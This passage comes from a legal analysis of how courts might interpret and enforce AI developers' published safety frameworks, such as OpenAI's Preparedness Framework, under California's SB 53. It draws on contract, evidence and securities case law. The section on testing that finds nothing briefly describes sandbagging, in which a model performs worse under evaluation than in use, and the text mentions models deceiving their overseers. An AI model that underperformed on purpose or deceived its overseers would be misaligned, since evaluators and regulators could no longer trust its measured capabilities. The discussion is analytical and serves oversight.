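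Friedman had also testified that the registration should have taken no more than 70 days. He took that figure, the median for companies of all kinds, from an SEC report. The appeals court thought the median might be a starting point for discussion, but the jury had to decide whether Diners' Club had acted reasonably in its own circumstances.

The same limits would apply to an AI expert. The witness could testify that developers commonly hire outsiders to attack their safeguards before a release, and describe what those outsiders do, but could not testify that "sufficiently minimize" obliged OpenAI to hire them. Two weeks of such testing would not be a breach just because the median developer spent three.

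A party can't avoid the rule by calling its argument "trade usage". In *Good Hill v. Deutsche Bank* (Commercial Division Blog, 2017), the bank wanted an expert to explain how the market understood a clause in the derivatives association's standard terms. The trial judge refused, and a New York appeals court upheld the refusal. The appeals court conceded that the clause was confusing but did not think it was so technical that a court needed help to understand it. This is hard to reconcile fully with the Argentine bond case, where another court wanted evidence of market usage before it would interpret the same association's definitions. The best explanation may be that an expert can report how dealers use a word but can't interpret a badly written sentence for the judge. On that view, a court should hear an expert on "zero-day exploit" (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't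 yet know about) but should be reluctant to hear one on "sufficiently minimize".

### Conflicts of interest and neutral experts

Most people who know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities work or have worked for a frontier developer, and many own shares in one. A witness from a rival company has a commercial interest in the result and may worry about being asked on the stand how their own employer applies its thresholds. Independent testers depend on developers for early access to models. Some former employees have had reasons to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to take vested equity from departing staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms from its exit agreements. Such an agreement would not excuse anyone from answering a subpoena, but it could discourage people from volunteering as experts.

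Judges seldom exclude a witness for having such ties. They leave the other side to expose those ties in cross-examination, which works badly if every available witness has them.

A court can also appoint its own expert, under Rule 706 in the federal courts and section 730 of the Evidence Code in California. Courts rarely do this. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about a fifth had ever appointed one.

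*Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2026) shows how a neutral expert can help. Alexion had bought a small biotechnology company, which promised that it had made its experimental drug "in compliance in all material respects" with federal manufacturing rules. Some of the drug turned out to be contaminated. At trial in Delaware, the two sides' experts "diverged along party lines", so Vice Chancellor Zurn appointed a neutral expert, Robert Sharpnack, who had spent 32 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two decades advising manufacturers.

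Zurn decided for herself what "in all material respects" meant, relying on earlier Delaware decisions that use the phrase to screen out trivial faults. Sharpnack testified that it was not an FDA term of art. Zurn also decided which parts of the FDA's guidance applied. An expert for the seller had said that most of it covered only drugs made for sale, but Zurn read the guidance and found no such limit. She used Sharpnack's opinion on a separate question, whether the factories had followed the rules.

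The seller objected that Sharpnack had little experience with this type of drug. Zurn replied that the manufacturing faults were not specific to that type. A court could reason the same way about AI and appoint, say, a government biosecurity specialist who had never worked for a developer. It would not find anyone with as long in the field as Sharpnack's 53 years. The process also took time. Sharpnack delivered his report in June 2025, and Zurn ruled in May 2026.

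### How well judges read technical words

American patent law has tested judges' reading of technical language more thoroughly than any other field has. Herbert Markman owned a patent on a system for tracking clothes in a dry-cleaning shop. He sued Westview Instruments, whose system recorded invoices and charges but did not track the clothes. They disagreed about what "inventory" meant in the patent. After hearing Markman's expert, a jury found that Westview had infringed. The trial judge overrode the verdict because he read "inventory" to include the clothes.

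In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges, not juries, decide what a patent claim means, even when the disputed word is a term of art. Justice Souter found that history did not settle the question, so he considered whether judges or juries would interpret patents better. He wrote that judges routinely interpret documents and can test an expert's proposed definition against the rest of the patent. He also wanted a patent to mean the same thing across lawsuits. That last reason would apply to a published framework too, though *Markman* concerns only patents.

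Kimberly Moore, a law professor who later joined the Federal Circuit, studied how often that court disagreed with trial judges about the meaning of patent claims. *Markman Eight Years Later* (2005) covers the claim-interpretation appeals the court decided from 1996 to 2003, including those it affirmed without an opinion. She found that the court rejected the trial judge's reading of 34.5 percent of the disputed terms, and that in 29.7 percent of the cases the error was serious enough to overturn the judgment.

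David Schwartz extended the period to 2007 in *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) and found at least one misread term in about 38 percent of cases. He found no evidence that judges improved after the Federal Circuit had reviewed more of their rulings. Jonas Anderson and Peter Menell covered 2000 to 2011 in *Informal Deference* (2014) and found that the reversal rate fell from nearly 40 percent of terms to about a quarter after the *Phillips* decision of 2005.

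The studies cover an unusually hard set of words, because most patent suits settle and a losing party is more likely to pay for an appeal when the reading is doubtful and a lot of money depends on it. They also leave out errors that nobody appealed. They therefore don't show that judges misunderstand a third of the technical words they meet.

A reversal also shows only that the appeal judges preferred another reading. They considered the question afresh, with no independent way to check which reading was correct. Anderson and Menell thought the later fall in the reversal rate came partly from appeal judges quietly giving trial judges more leeway. If so, the rate could drop without anyone reading patents more accurately. Since *Teva v. Sandoz* in 2015, the Federal Circuit has had to defer to some of the factual findings behind an interpretation, so newer rates would not be directly comparable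 with older ones.

The figures suggest that an early ruling on the meaning of "High capability" could easily be overturned. Patent judges had expert help, a settled set of rules and thousands of earlier cases, and specialists still often disagreed with them. The first judge to interpret a safety framework will have expert help but few settled rules or earlier cases to rely on.

### Judging compliance with a technical standard

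Expert evidence matters even more for the second job, deciding whether the facts meet the standard. In *Akorn v. Fresenius*, a judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery did this on a large scale. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. Anonymous letters then accused Akorn of breaking the FDA's rules on laboratory data. Fresenius investigated and called off the purchase a year after signing, and Akorn sued to make Fresenius complete it.

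The FDA expects a drug company to be able to show who recorded each test result, when, and whether anyone later changed it. Computer systems must restrict who can alter the data and log who used the equipment. Federal regulations contain some of these requirements, and agency guidance explains them further. Akorn had promised in its merger agreement with Fresenius that it complied with the regulations. A breach would release Fresenius only if Akorn fell so far short of the promise that one would reasonably expect a "Material Adverse Effect" on the company. Fresenius also relied on other grounds, including the collapse in Akorn's business after signing.

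In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, the parties prepared for trial in eleven weeks, submitted 1,892 exhibits, and deposed 14 experts, seven of whom testified in person over five days. Vice Chancellor Laster (2018) found that Fresenius had proved its case on the balance of probabilities. One of Akorn's own experts had conceded that the company was not fully open with the FDA about its problems, and Laster went further, calling its presentation to the agency misleading. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018).

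The contract's test was the effect on the business, so the judge could consider what it would cost to repair the data systems and how long new products would be delayed. He didn't need to invent a scientific standard for how bad the data had to be. He put the damage at about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's value in the deal. OpenAI's definition of High capability uses the term "significantly increase" without a comparable measure. An expert could estimate how much a model raises a novice's chance of success, but the framework doesn't relate that increase to money or lives in a way that a court could measure.

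The FDA had also been inspecting laboratories for decades before the dispute, so the experts could compare the company's logs with rules that inspectors regularly apply. No agency inspects AI models for High capability, so the experts in an AI case would first have to persuade the judge that their tests measure it.

### What a proxy evaluation proves

Developers rarely test directly for the capability that worries them. They don't, for example, ask volunteers to make a real pathogen with a chatbot's help. OpenAI uses automated "Scalable Evaluations" as proxies. For biological weapons, these cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory work. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to indicate that the model *may* have reached the capability threshold. If the company wants better evidence,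 it can order a "deep dive", such as running a trial in a real laboratory or having human experts attack the model.

In its later governance document, OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them (scoring high enough to raise concern) "does not establish" that a model has it. The developer will therefore probably quote this sentence if a claimant proves only that a model exceeded its indicative threshold.

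A proxy can be better evidence that a model is below a capability threshold than that it is above it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new models are over the threshold. An evaluation correctly flags 90 percent of those 300 (270 models) and wrongly flags 40 percent of the other 700 (280 models). Of the 550 flagged models, 270 are over the threshold, or 49 percent, so a flag leaves the claimant just short of "more likely than not". Of the 450 unflagged models, only 30 are over the threshold, or about 7 percent, so the absence of a flag is fairly strong evidence for the developer.

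The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the evaluation wrongly flagged 20 percent of models below the threshold instead of 40, a flagged model would be over the threshold in 270 cases out of 410, or 66 percent, and the claimant would win on the score alone. OpenAI says it aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most of the models they flag are over the threshold and that they miss few of those that are. Measuring either rate would require a set of models whose true status was already known. Nobody has one, so an expert who gave the court exact error rates for a biology benchmark would have to explain where they came from.

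The developers' own documents won't always fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of the twelve-company survey mentioned earlier, scores risk analysis and evaluation separately. That category includes turning a limit on risk into something measurable. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 28 percent in it.

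A claimant's best evidence would probably be a deep dive or an actual incident. If ordinary criminals had used the model to break into a well-defended hospital network, an expert could infer the model's capability from the attack and would hardly need the benchmark. The developer could still argue that the criminals were more skilled than they looked, or that another tool did the hard part.

### When testing finds nothing

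A model can have an ability that its testers fail to bring out. They may give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong software tools. The model may refuse to answer because its developer trained it to refuse, or it may perform worse in testing than it would in normal use, which researchers call sandbagging. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI tries to do this by using the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, but it still treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do.

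Testers can miss a capability by chance alone. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its independent attempts to break into a certain kind of network. Testers who run 20 attempts have a 36 percent chance of seeing no success (0.95^20 = 0.36), while a criminal who runs 100 has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one.

A very similar problem arose with the drug in the Alexion case. The manufacturer used a commercial kit to look for leftover protein from the cells in which it grew the drug. The kit's instructions required each laboratory to check that the kit worked for its own product, but the manufacturer did not do this properly. The kit failed to detect the excess protein. Alexion later found that the kit was not sensitive enough and might understate the contamination by a factor of ten. An expert for the seller admitted under cross-examination that the manufacturer's checks did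 not show how much of the protein the kit could detect. Zurn gave the clean results no weight as proof that the drug was uncontaminated.

A claimant could attack a developer's reassuring test results in the same way, by asking whether the developer checked that the test could catch a model that had the capability. This could discredit the developer's evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous. Alexion also had new measurements that showed too much protein. A claimant in an AI case would similarly want its own expert to test the same model more thoroughly and find the capability.

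If an expert elicits the capability in 2028 with software that did not exist when the developer released the model in 2026, the developer will say that the model could not do it in 2026. OpenAI's commitment to test with the best "presently-available" tools supports that argument. The claimant would respond that the framework treats a test result as a minimum because better tools are likely to appear, so the developer had already accepted that the model could do more than its tests revealed. Courts are unlikely to let a claimant rely on tools that nobody could have foreseen, but tools that were a few months away are a harder case.

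The claimant's expert will also need access to the model, perhaps including the version that doesn't refuse requests, which only the developer has. A court can order the developer to provide access under confidentiality terms. If the developer offers a summary of results when it could have produced the full records, the judge or jury should view the summary with distrust under section 412 of California's Evidence Code.

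### "Has reached" and "cannot rule out"

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. A developer's uncertainty about whether its model crossed a threshold therefore usually helps the developer, unless uncertainty is enough to trigger the commitment under the framework.

Suppose a developer's framework requires two safeguards for High models: a filter on dangerous requests and a system that monitors the model's own conduct. The developer tests a new model, gets mixed results, and announces that it will treat the model as High as a precaution, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer in this example then installs the filter but not the monitoring, and someone with the right to sue does so over the missing safeguard. The developer answers that the model never reached High, so it owed neither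 safeguard and installed the filter only out of caution. After hearing the experts, the judge thinks there was a 30 percent chance that the model was over the threshold.

If the duty applies to a model that has reached High, the claimant loses, because 30 percent is less than half. If it applies whenever the developer cannot rule out High, the claimant should win. The standard of proof is the same, but the claimant now has to prove that the evidence did not rule out High when the developer released the model, and the developer's own announcement nearly proves that.

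OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a different trigger for each of three duties. It applies to any deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching" a threshold not already covered by an earlier safeguards report. The company starts work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold. Only a system that has reached the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release. The table adds a hypothetical "cannot rule out" trigger and shows what a judge would probably decide about the same model under each wording.

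| Wording of the trigger | What the claimant has to prove | Who wins at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a plausible chance of reaching High | High was a realistic possibility | Claimant |
| The developer cannot rule out High | The available evidence left High open | Claimant |
| The model appears likely to cross into High | The available evidence pointed towards High | Probably the developer |
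| The model has reached High | The model had the capability | Developer |

At 60 percent, the claimant would win on every row if the evidence behind the estimate was available before release. At 2 percent, the second row becomes difficult because nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty. A court would have to decide how much doubt the phrase allows, and an expert could help by explaining how sure testers normally are before they say they have ruled something out.

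The company's announcement that it was labeling its model High is evidence that the model crossed the threshold, and a court would admit it as the company's own statement. But the company said it chose the label because it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the announcement is better evidence of the company's doubt than of the model's capability. Judges may also hesitate to treat a precaution as an admission, because that would give other developers a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

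To win under "has reached", the claimant would need more evidence, such as an internal report showing that most of the developer's specialists thought the model had crossed the threshold. The announcement could also support a different claim. If it led customers to believe the model had all the safeguards for High, the company might have misled them even though the model never reached the threshold.

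In a suit against OpenAI, the attorney general could argue that the company must treat a model as crossing a threshold whenever it cannot rule this out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has done this out of caution. The attorney general would argue that this statement describes the company's published method, which SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI would answer that the sentence begins with "For example" and reports what it did in the past. On the wording alone OpenAI has the better argument, though the same passage says that the company incorporates "appropriate safety margins". An expert could testify about what margins testers usually leave.

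## Ambiguous wording and decisions the developer reserves to itself

Sometimes a term still has two reasonable readings after a judge has considered the definitions, industry usage and expert testimony. Suppose a framework requires "continuous monitoring" of any High model. The developer takes this to mean software that checks the model's answers around the clock, while a bank that bought access to the model thinks it also requires staff on duty to act on the alerts. The framework doesn't define the phrase, and other companies use it both ways. The court still has to pick a reading, and California has several rules for doing so.

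### What the developer privately meant

Courts give little weight to private intentions because they follow an objective theory of contract, under which words mean what a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood. In *Winet v. Price* (1992), a man had signed a release of all claims, known and unknown, against his former lawyer, but later said he never meant to give up the unknown ones. A California appeal court held that his undisclosed intention was irrelevant. The developer's drafters likewise couldn't settle the monitoring dispute by testifying that they had only software in mind.

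The drafters' emails could still matter because, under section 1649 of California's Civil Code, a court reads an ambiguous promise the way the person making it believed the other side understood it. If a drafter had written to a colleague that "customers will assume somebody is watching", the email would hurt the developer even if the drafter meant only that software would be watching.

Section 1864 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure contains a similar rule and adds that, if two readings are equally proper, the court takes the one more favorable to the party the provision was made to benefit. A promise to monitor a dangerous model is presumably made to benefit the customer, so the second rule would favor the bank.

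These rules depend on someone having received the promise. Under SB 53 no one receives the promise, so a court would instead have to ask what the developer expected informed readers to understand.

### What the developer did before the dispute

The parties' conduct is often better evidence of what a contract means than testimony is. The leading California example is *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), decided by the state's Supreme Court. City of Hope, a research hospital, had given Genentech a secret scientific discovery in return for royalties under a 1976 contract. Genentech later licensed other companies and did not tell the hospital about some of the licenses. The lawyers who had negotiated for each side gave "widely divergent" accounts of what the contract meant, and the jury believed the hospital.

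On appeal, Genentech argued that the jury should not have heard evidence that it hid licenses from the hospital. The court disagreed because a party's conduct after signing a contract, but before any dispute over it, can show how that party understood the words. Hiding the licenses suggested that Genentech did not believe its own reading. The evidence also answered Genentech's argument that the hospital had accepted this reading by not complaining, since the hospital did not know about the licenses. The court threw out the punitive damages on another ground but upheld the contract verdict.

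In the monitoring example, the bank would want to know how the developer had monitored its earlier High models. If the developer had a night shift reviewing alerts, then ended it without saying so in its next safety report, a jury could infer that the developer thought the framework required a night shift. The developer could answer that the shift had always gone beyond what the framework required. Conduct after the dispute began would be much weaker evidence, because either side might be acting with the lawsuit in mind.

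*City of Hope* also confirms that a California jury may interpret the contract itself if the meaning depends on which witness to believe.

### Reading the doubt against the author

If other methods of interpretation leave the meaning uncertain, courts read the words against the party that caused the uncertainty. Section 1654 of the California Civil Code contains this rule, which lawyers call contra proferentem. Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation* (2023), jurors use the rule only if they have considered all the other instructions and still cannot agree on a meaning. According to decisions quoted with the instruction, the rule applies with particular force to take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and with even more force when a lawyer prepared the text.

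The bank would probably benefit from the rule if its contract incorporated the framework. The California Supreme Court rejected Genentech's argument that the rule has no place in a negotiated contract, so the bank's bargaining over other terms wouldn't help the developer. The developer would have a stronger argument if the bank itself had proposed the phrase "continuous monitoring".

Contra proferentem fits an enforcement action under SB 53 less well, because section 1654 is about contracts. Under section 1429 of the same code, courts interpret other obligations by the rules for statutes of a similar nature. It isn't obvious how this applies to a private document that a statute makes binding, but it suggests that courts should look to the Act's purpose rather than to contra proferentem. That would help the attorney general, because judges must construe SB 53 liberally. The developer would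 reply that courts often resolve real doubts about a punitive law in the defendant's favor. But that tradition protects people from laws the state drafted badly, and it is hard to see why it should protect a company that drafted its own commitments badly.

The reasons for contra proferentem only partly apply here. The best argument for using the rule is that the developer alone wrote the text and could have made it clearer. The rule also protects people who relied on words they had no power to change. The attorney general is not in that position, though some of the public might be.

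There is also a practical objection to applying section 1654 to developers. An insurer that keeps losing over an ambiguous clause still has to sell a policy that covers something, but SB 53 leaves the content of a framework largely to the developer. A company that lost over "continuous monitoring" could delete "continuous" at the next revision. I can't confidently predict how a court would rule, but it could well decline to apply section 1654 directly and still hold the developer's choice of words against it.

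### How far readers overestimate agreement

All of these rules depend on a judge noticing that the words are ambiguous. Judges usually rely on their own sense of the language for that, and an experiment with insurance clauses suggests that this sense is unreliable. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) used two clauses over which courts had disagreed. In one scenario, the question was whether "pollution" had caused a lung disease that workers caught from contaminated sand. In the other, it was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage to a house shaken by blasting at a neighboring ski lodge.

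The researchers recruited 120 people from the line at a concession stand in a park and gave each one story. Each person answered yes, no or can't decide, and then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. For half of them, a yes meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not have to pay, but this made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers then gave the stories to 64 judges at a conference, using only the version in which a yes meant that the insurer did not have to pay. They asked the judges to estimate how many other judges, as well as how many laypeople, would give the same answer.

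| Story and answer | Laypeople who gave it (%) | Their average estimate (%) | Judges who gave it (%) | Their average estimate for other judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45.0 | 60.5 | 12.1 | 69.5 |
| Pollution: no | 41.7 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 68.8 |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13.3 | 38.4 | 27.3 | 77.2 |
| Earth movement: yes | 40.0 | 67.4 | 22.6 | 71.0 |
| Earth movement: no | 40.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
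| Earth movement: can't decide | 20.0 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 79.0 |

On average, laypeople overestimated agreement by 19.4 percentage points in the pollution story and 23.5 points in the other story. Judges overestimated agreement among judges by 25.9 and 15.0 points respectively, and agreement with laypeople by 16.9 and 21.8 points. Most people in both groups were at least moderately confident in their answers.

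The judges' averages need careful reading because more than half of the total error in the pollution story came from the nine judges who couldn't decide. Such judges are likely to call the clause ambiguous, which does no harm. The 22 judges who saw no earth movement were almost exactly right about their colleagues. The minority who said yes are more worrying. The four judges who found pollution expected, on average, about 70 percent of their colleagues to agree, and a judge who believes that might well rule that the clause is clear.

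The researchers also chose stories that had already divided the courts, so the results don't show how often people disagree about contracts in general. A later, larger study, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, found the same bias, but the strength of the bias varied between contexts for reasons the study could not explain.

A phrase such as "significantly assist" would probably produce this error. Two judges may each find it clear but read it in opposite ways. California's rule that judges must provisionally consider outside evidence gives some protection. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges also treat disagreement among courts as evidence of ambiguity, though a federal appeals court had refused to do so in 1992. There are no earlier decisions on safety frameworks to compare, but a judge could consider whether independent researchers read a threshold differently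 before anyone sued.

*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) goes further and proposes adopting whichever reading the majority chooses in a large representative survey. That might work for "pollution", but the public's reading of "reasonably hardened targets" would be of little use, and a survey of security specialists would require deciding who counts as one. A 52 to 48 vote would also produce a winner without showing that the phrase had a settled meaning.

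### Final say for an internal group

Developers can also write a framework that leaves doubtful questions to their own people. OpenAI gives much of this work to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes "the final determination" when it is ambiguous whether the framework covers a model. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold draws on both test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group decides when to order a deep dive on a model that may be near the Critical threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards for a release sufficiently minimize the risk.

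In court, OpenAI might argue that a judge should not review any of these decisions. The clause on coverage best supports that argument, but it applies only "in cases of ambiguity", and a judge could decide whether there was any. The framework lists every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally as an example of a covered deployment, so there would be no ambiguity for the group to resolve if it declared that a new flagship model was not covered. Ambiguity is more likely with an incremental update, because the framework covers one only if its capabilities have increased by an "unexpectedly significant" amount.

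"Final" probably doesn't mean final against outsiders either. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can decide without the group, and makes all the final decisions on deployment, which the board can reverse. Since leadership and the board can both override the group's determination, calling it final looks like a rule about who does what at OpenAI, and the text doesn't mention courts.

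### What the other decisions leave to a court

Lawyers would also argue from what the clause leaves out. Courts sometimes infer that an author who expressly granted a power in one place did not intend to grant it elsewhere. OpenAI wrote "final determination" for coverage and "retains discretion" for deep dives, but used neither phrase for threshold findings or the meaning of High. So the company knew how to reserve a decision and apparently didn't reserve those two. OpenAI has called some of its cybersecurity wording ambiguous, but a power to decide which models the framework covers would not settle which safeguards a covered model needs.

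The inference is only moderately strong, because people who write long policies don't always check each phrase against the others. It is weakest for safeguards, because an appendix puts the leadership in charge of "accepting any residual risks", and OpenAI could argue that this includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. But under the main text, High models "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release. If the leadership could accept any risk, that requirement would have no effect.

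Under section 1652 of California's Civil Code, as Justia reproduces it, a court reconciles conflicting contract clauses by giving each some effect, as far as the contract's general purpose allows. On that approach, the leadership could accept whatever risk remained after the safeguards had met the standard, but could not waive the standard.

An attorney general who argues that OpenAI's framework under SB 53 includes the governance details of the *Preparedness Framework* would have to accept the discretion those details give OpenAI as well as the duties they impose, because they include most of the clauses discussed here.

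### Good faith and holistic judgment

In a contract case, the duty of good faith limits even a valid reservation of discretion. California courts imply this duty into every contract, and it matters most when one side has a discretionary power that affects the other. But it can't override an express permission. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), a commercial lease allowed the landlord to end the lease if the tenant asked to sublet. The tenant asked, and the landlord ended the lease to take the profit from higher rents. The California Supreme Court found no bad faith because the lease expressly permitted the landlord to do this.

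How closely a court reviews a party's judgment also depends on what is being judged. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), from the same court, a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping center if he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The court said that when a satisfaction clause concerns commercial quality or mechanical fitness, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. Honest dissatisfaction is enough to excuse the party if the clause concerns taste or personal judgment. The court applied this honesty test to the leases, partly because evaluating a lease involves so many factors.

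OpenAI could rely on that reasoning, since a holistic judgment based on all the evidence also involves many factors. A customer would answer that whether a model can break into a network is closer to a question of mechanical fitness, because it concerns what a machine can do. The customer's argument seems stronger on capability, while OpenAI's seems stronger on how to weigh conflicting tests. Even under the honesty test, OpenAI would lose if its leaders had fixed the release date first and told the group what to find.

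The implied duty belongs to contract law, so the attorney general couldn't simply invoke it under SB 53. But the wording of the framework may have the same effect. A company that promises to judge a model on "the totality of available evidence" breaks that promise if its decision-makers ignore an unfavorable report. The attorney general could then prove a failure to comply without proving that the model had crossed the threshold, and the judge would not have to choose between rival experts.

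### The expert panel on artificial general intelligence

Commercial parties that don't trust each other to make a technical finding can leave it to a neutral expert. Microsoft and OpenAI did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term at least as contested as High capability. Their partnership had long depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to a press report cited in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), their 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion.

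In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, so neither could safely be the judge. Microsoft's announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

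Courts usually accept the finding of an expert the parties chose, unless there was fraud or the expert went beyond the question assigned. They also enforce the limits of that question. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), a sale agreement sent certain disputes about the final price to an independent auditor. Westinghouse tried to use the process to challenge the seller's past accounting methods, with about $2 billion at stake. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor's role was much narrower. Similarly, a panel empowered to verify AGI would have had no obvious authority to decide how much Microsoft was owed.

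The Safety Advisory Group lacks the panel's independence. Its members work for the company whose product they assess, serve one-year terms and depend on the leadership for reappointment. A court therefore has less reason to defer to their findings, even if those findings are honest.

The panel apparently never had to decide anything. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) reported that OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and that Microsoft's license to models and products would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect,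 though the contract could still contain some reference to AGI.

Because of the timing, the companies avoided a dispute over the revenue share. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, he gave no definition or test. A personal remark would not have been a formal declaration under the 2025 agreement, but a formal declaration would have led to that dispute.

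Microsoft and OpenAI could replace a vague technical trigger with dates and a cap because they were dividing money. A safety framework can't do the same, since a model may become dangerous well before any date the developer chose. But it could still require the developer to send disputed threshold findings to a panel of outside specialists, with a definition to apply. A court would then have much more reason to accept the answer.

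### When a technical finding is an opinion

A developer accused of making a false statement about its model can also argue that it only gave an opinion. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors in its registration document that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued over the statement.

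Justice Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false factual claim, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it uses a patented technology, and it doesn't use one. An opinion can also create liability if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis and the omission makes it misleading. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful expects the company to have made some meaningful inquiry. If the company's lawyers had advised that the conduct was unlawful, the statement could mislead even if the executives sincerely believed it. A company need not disclose every doubt, however, and one junior lawyer's dissent would not usually matter.

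If OpenAI announced that it believed its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk from a new model, after its Safety Advisory Group had found that they did not, leaving out the disagreement could make the opinion misleading. The framework allows the leadership to reject the group's recommendation, but readers of the framework would expect the announcement to reflect the group's assessment. "We ran the full set of evaluations" would be a statement of fact rather than an opinion.

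Scientific conclusions get some further protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), two companies sold rival drugs for the lungs of premature babies. Researchers published a journal article, based on hospital records, that associated one drug with fewer deaths. The maker of the other drug sued for false advertising, alleging that the article omitted data that would have explained the difference. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that a conclusion drawn from real data is not false advertising if scientists genuinely disagree about the subject and the article describes its data and methods accurately. The rival company could also quote the article's conclusions in its marketing.

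A developer that concluded its model fell below High would have a good argument by analogy to *ONY* if it published its tests in full, but a much weaker one if it published only the conclusion. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), the federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to extend *ONY* to sales material that presented a contested finding about a rival's plastic as fact. A company's safety report on its own model is somewhere between a journal article and a sales brochure. *ONY* also differs in that a competitor brought the suit, not a state enforcing a disclosure law.

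### The good-faith exemption in SB 53

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption appears in the second paragraph of subdivision (e), in the text published by Public.Law.

The exemption requires both honesty and reasonableness. It wouldn't protect an executive who sincerely believed that a model was below High but hadn't looked at the test results, because that belief was unreasonable. The reasonableness requirement makes the exemption stricter than *Omnicare*, where a sincere opinion is not false even if it was careless. But the exemption is more generous in also covering plain statements of fact.

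The duty to comply with the framework is in subdivision (a), which has no good-faith exception, and the exemption in (e) is limited to "this subdivision". The legislative history supports this reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exemption as a limit on the prohibition of false or misleading statements, and listed the duty to comply separately without any such limit. The distinction is defensible because a missing safeguard is dangerous whether or not the company knew it was missing, though a developer could argue that it makes little sense to excuse an honest mistake in a statement while punishing the same mistake in conduct.

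SB 53 gives developers no good-faith defense for breaking their frameworks, but they can write one into the framework. Suppose a developer honestly and reasonably concludes that a model is below High, releases it without the High safeguards, and announces that it has followed its framework. A court later finds that the model had reached High. The announcement is exempt from SB 53's ban on false statements because it was reasonable and made in good faith. If the framework required safeguards for any model that "has reached" High, the release violated it, and good faith could at most affect the size of the penalty. If the framework required them for any model that the developer "determines, in its reasonable judgment," to have reached High, the developer complied.

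## A worked example: the disputes over OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. A watchdog group called the Midas Project soon accused the company of breaking the new law. The group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, but that the company did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Misalignment here means conduct that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

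A court would first need to decide which document the Act made binding on the day of the release. It was probably version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI did not publish its *Frontier Governance Framework* until May 28, and both sides argued from the older text in February.

### One row of a table

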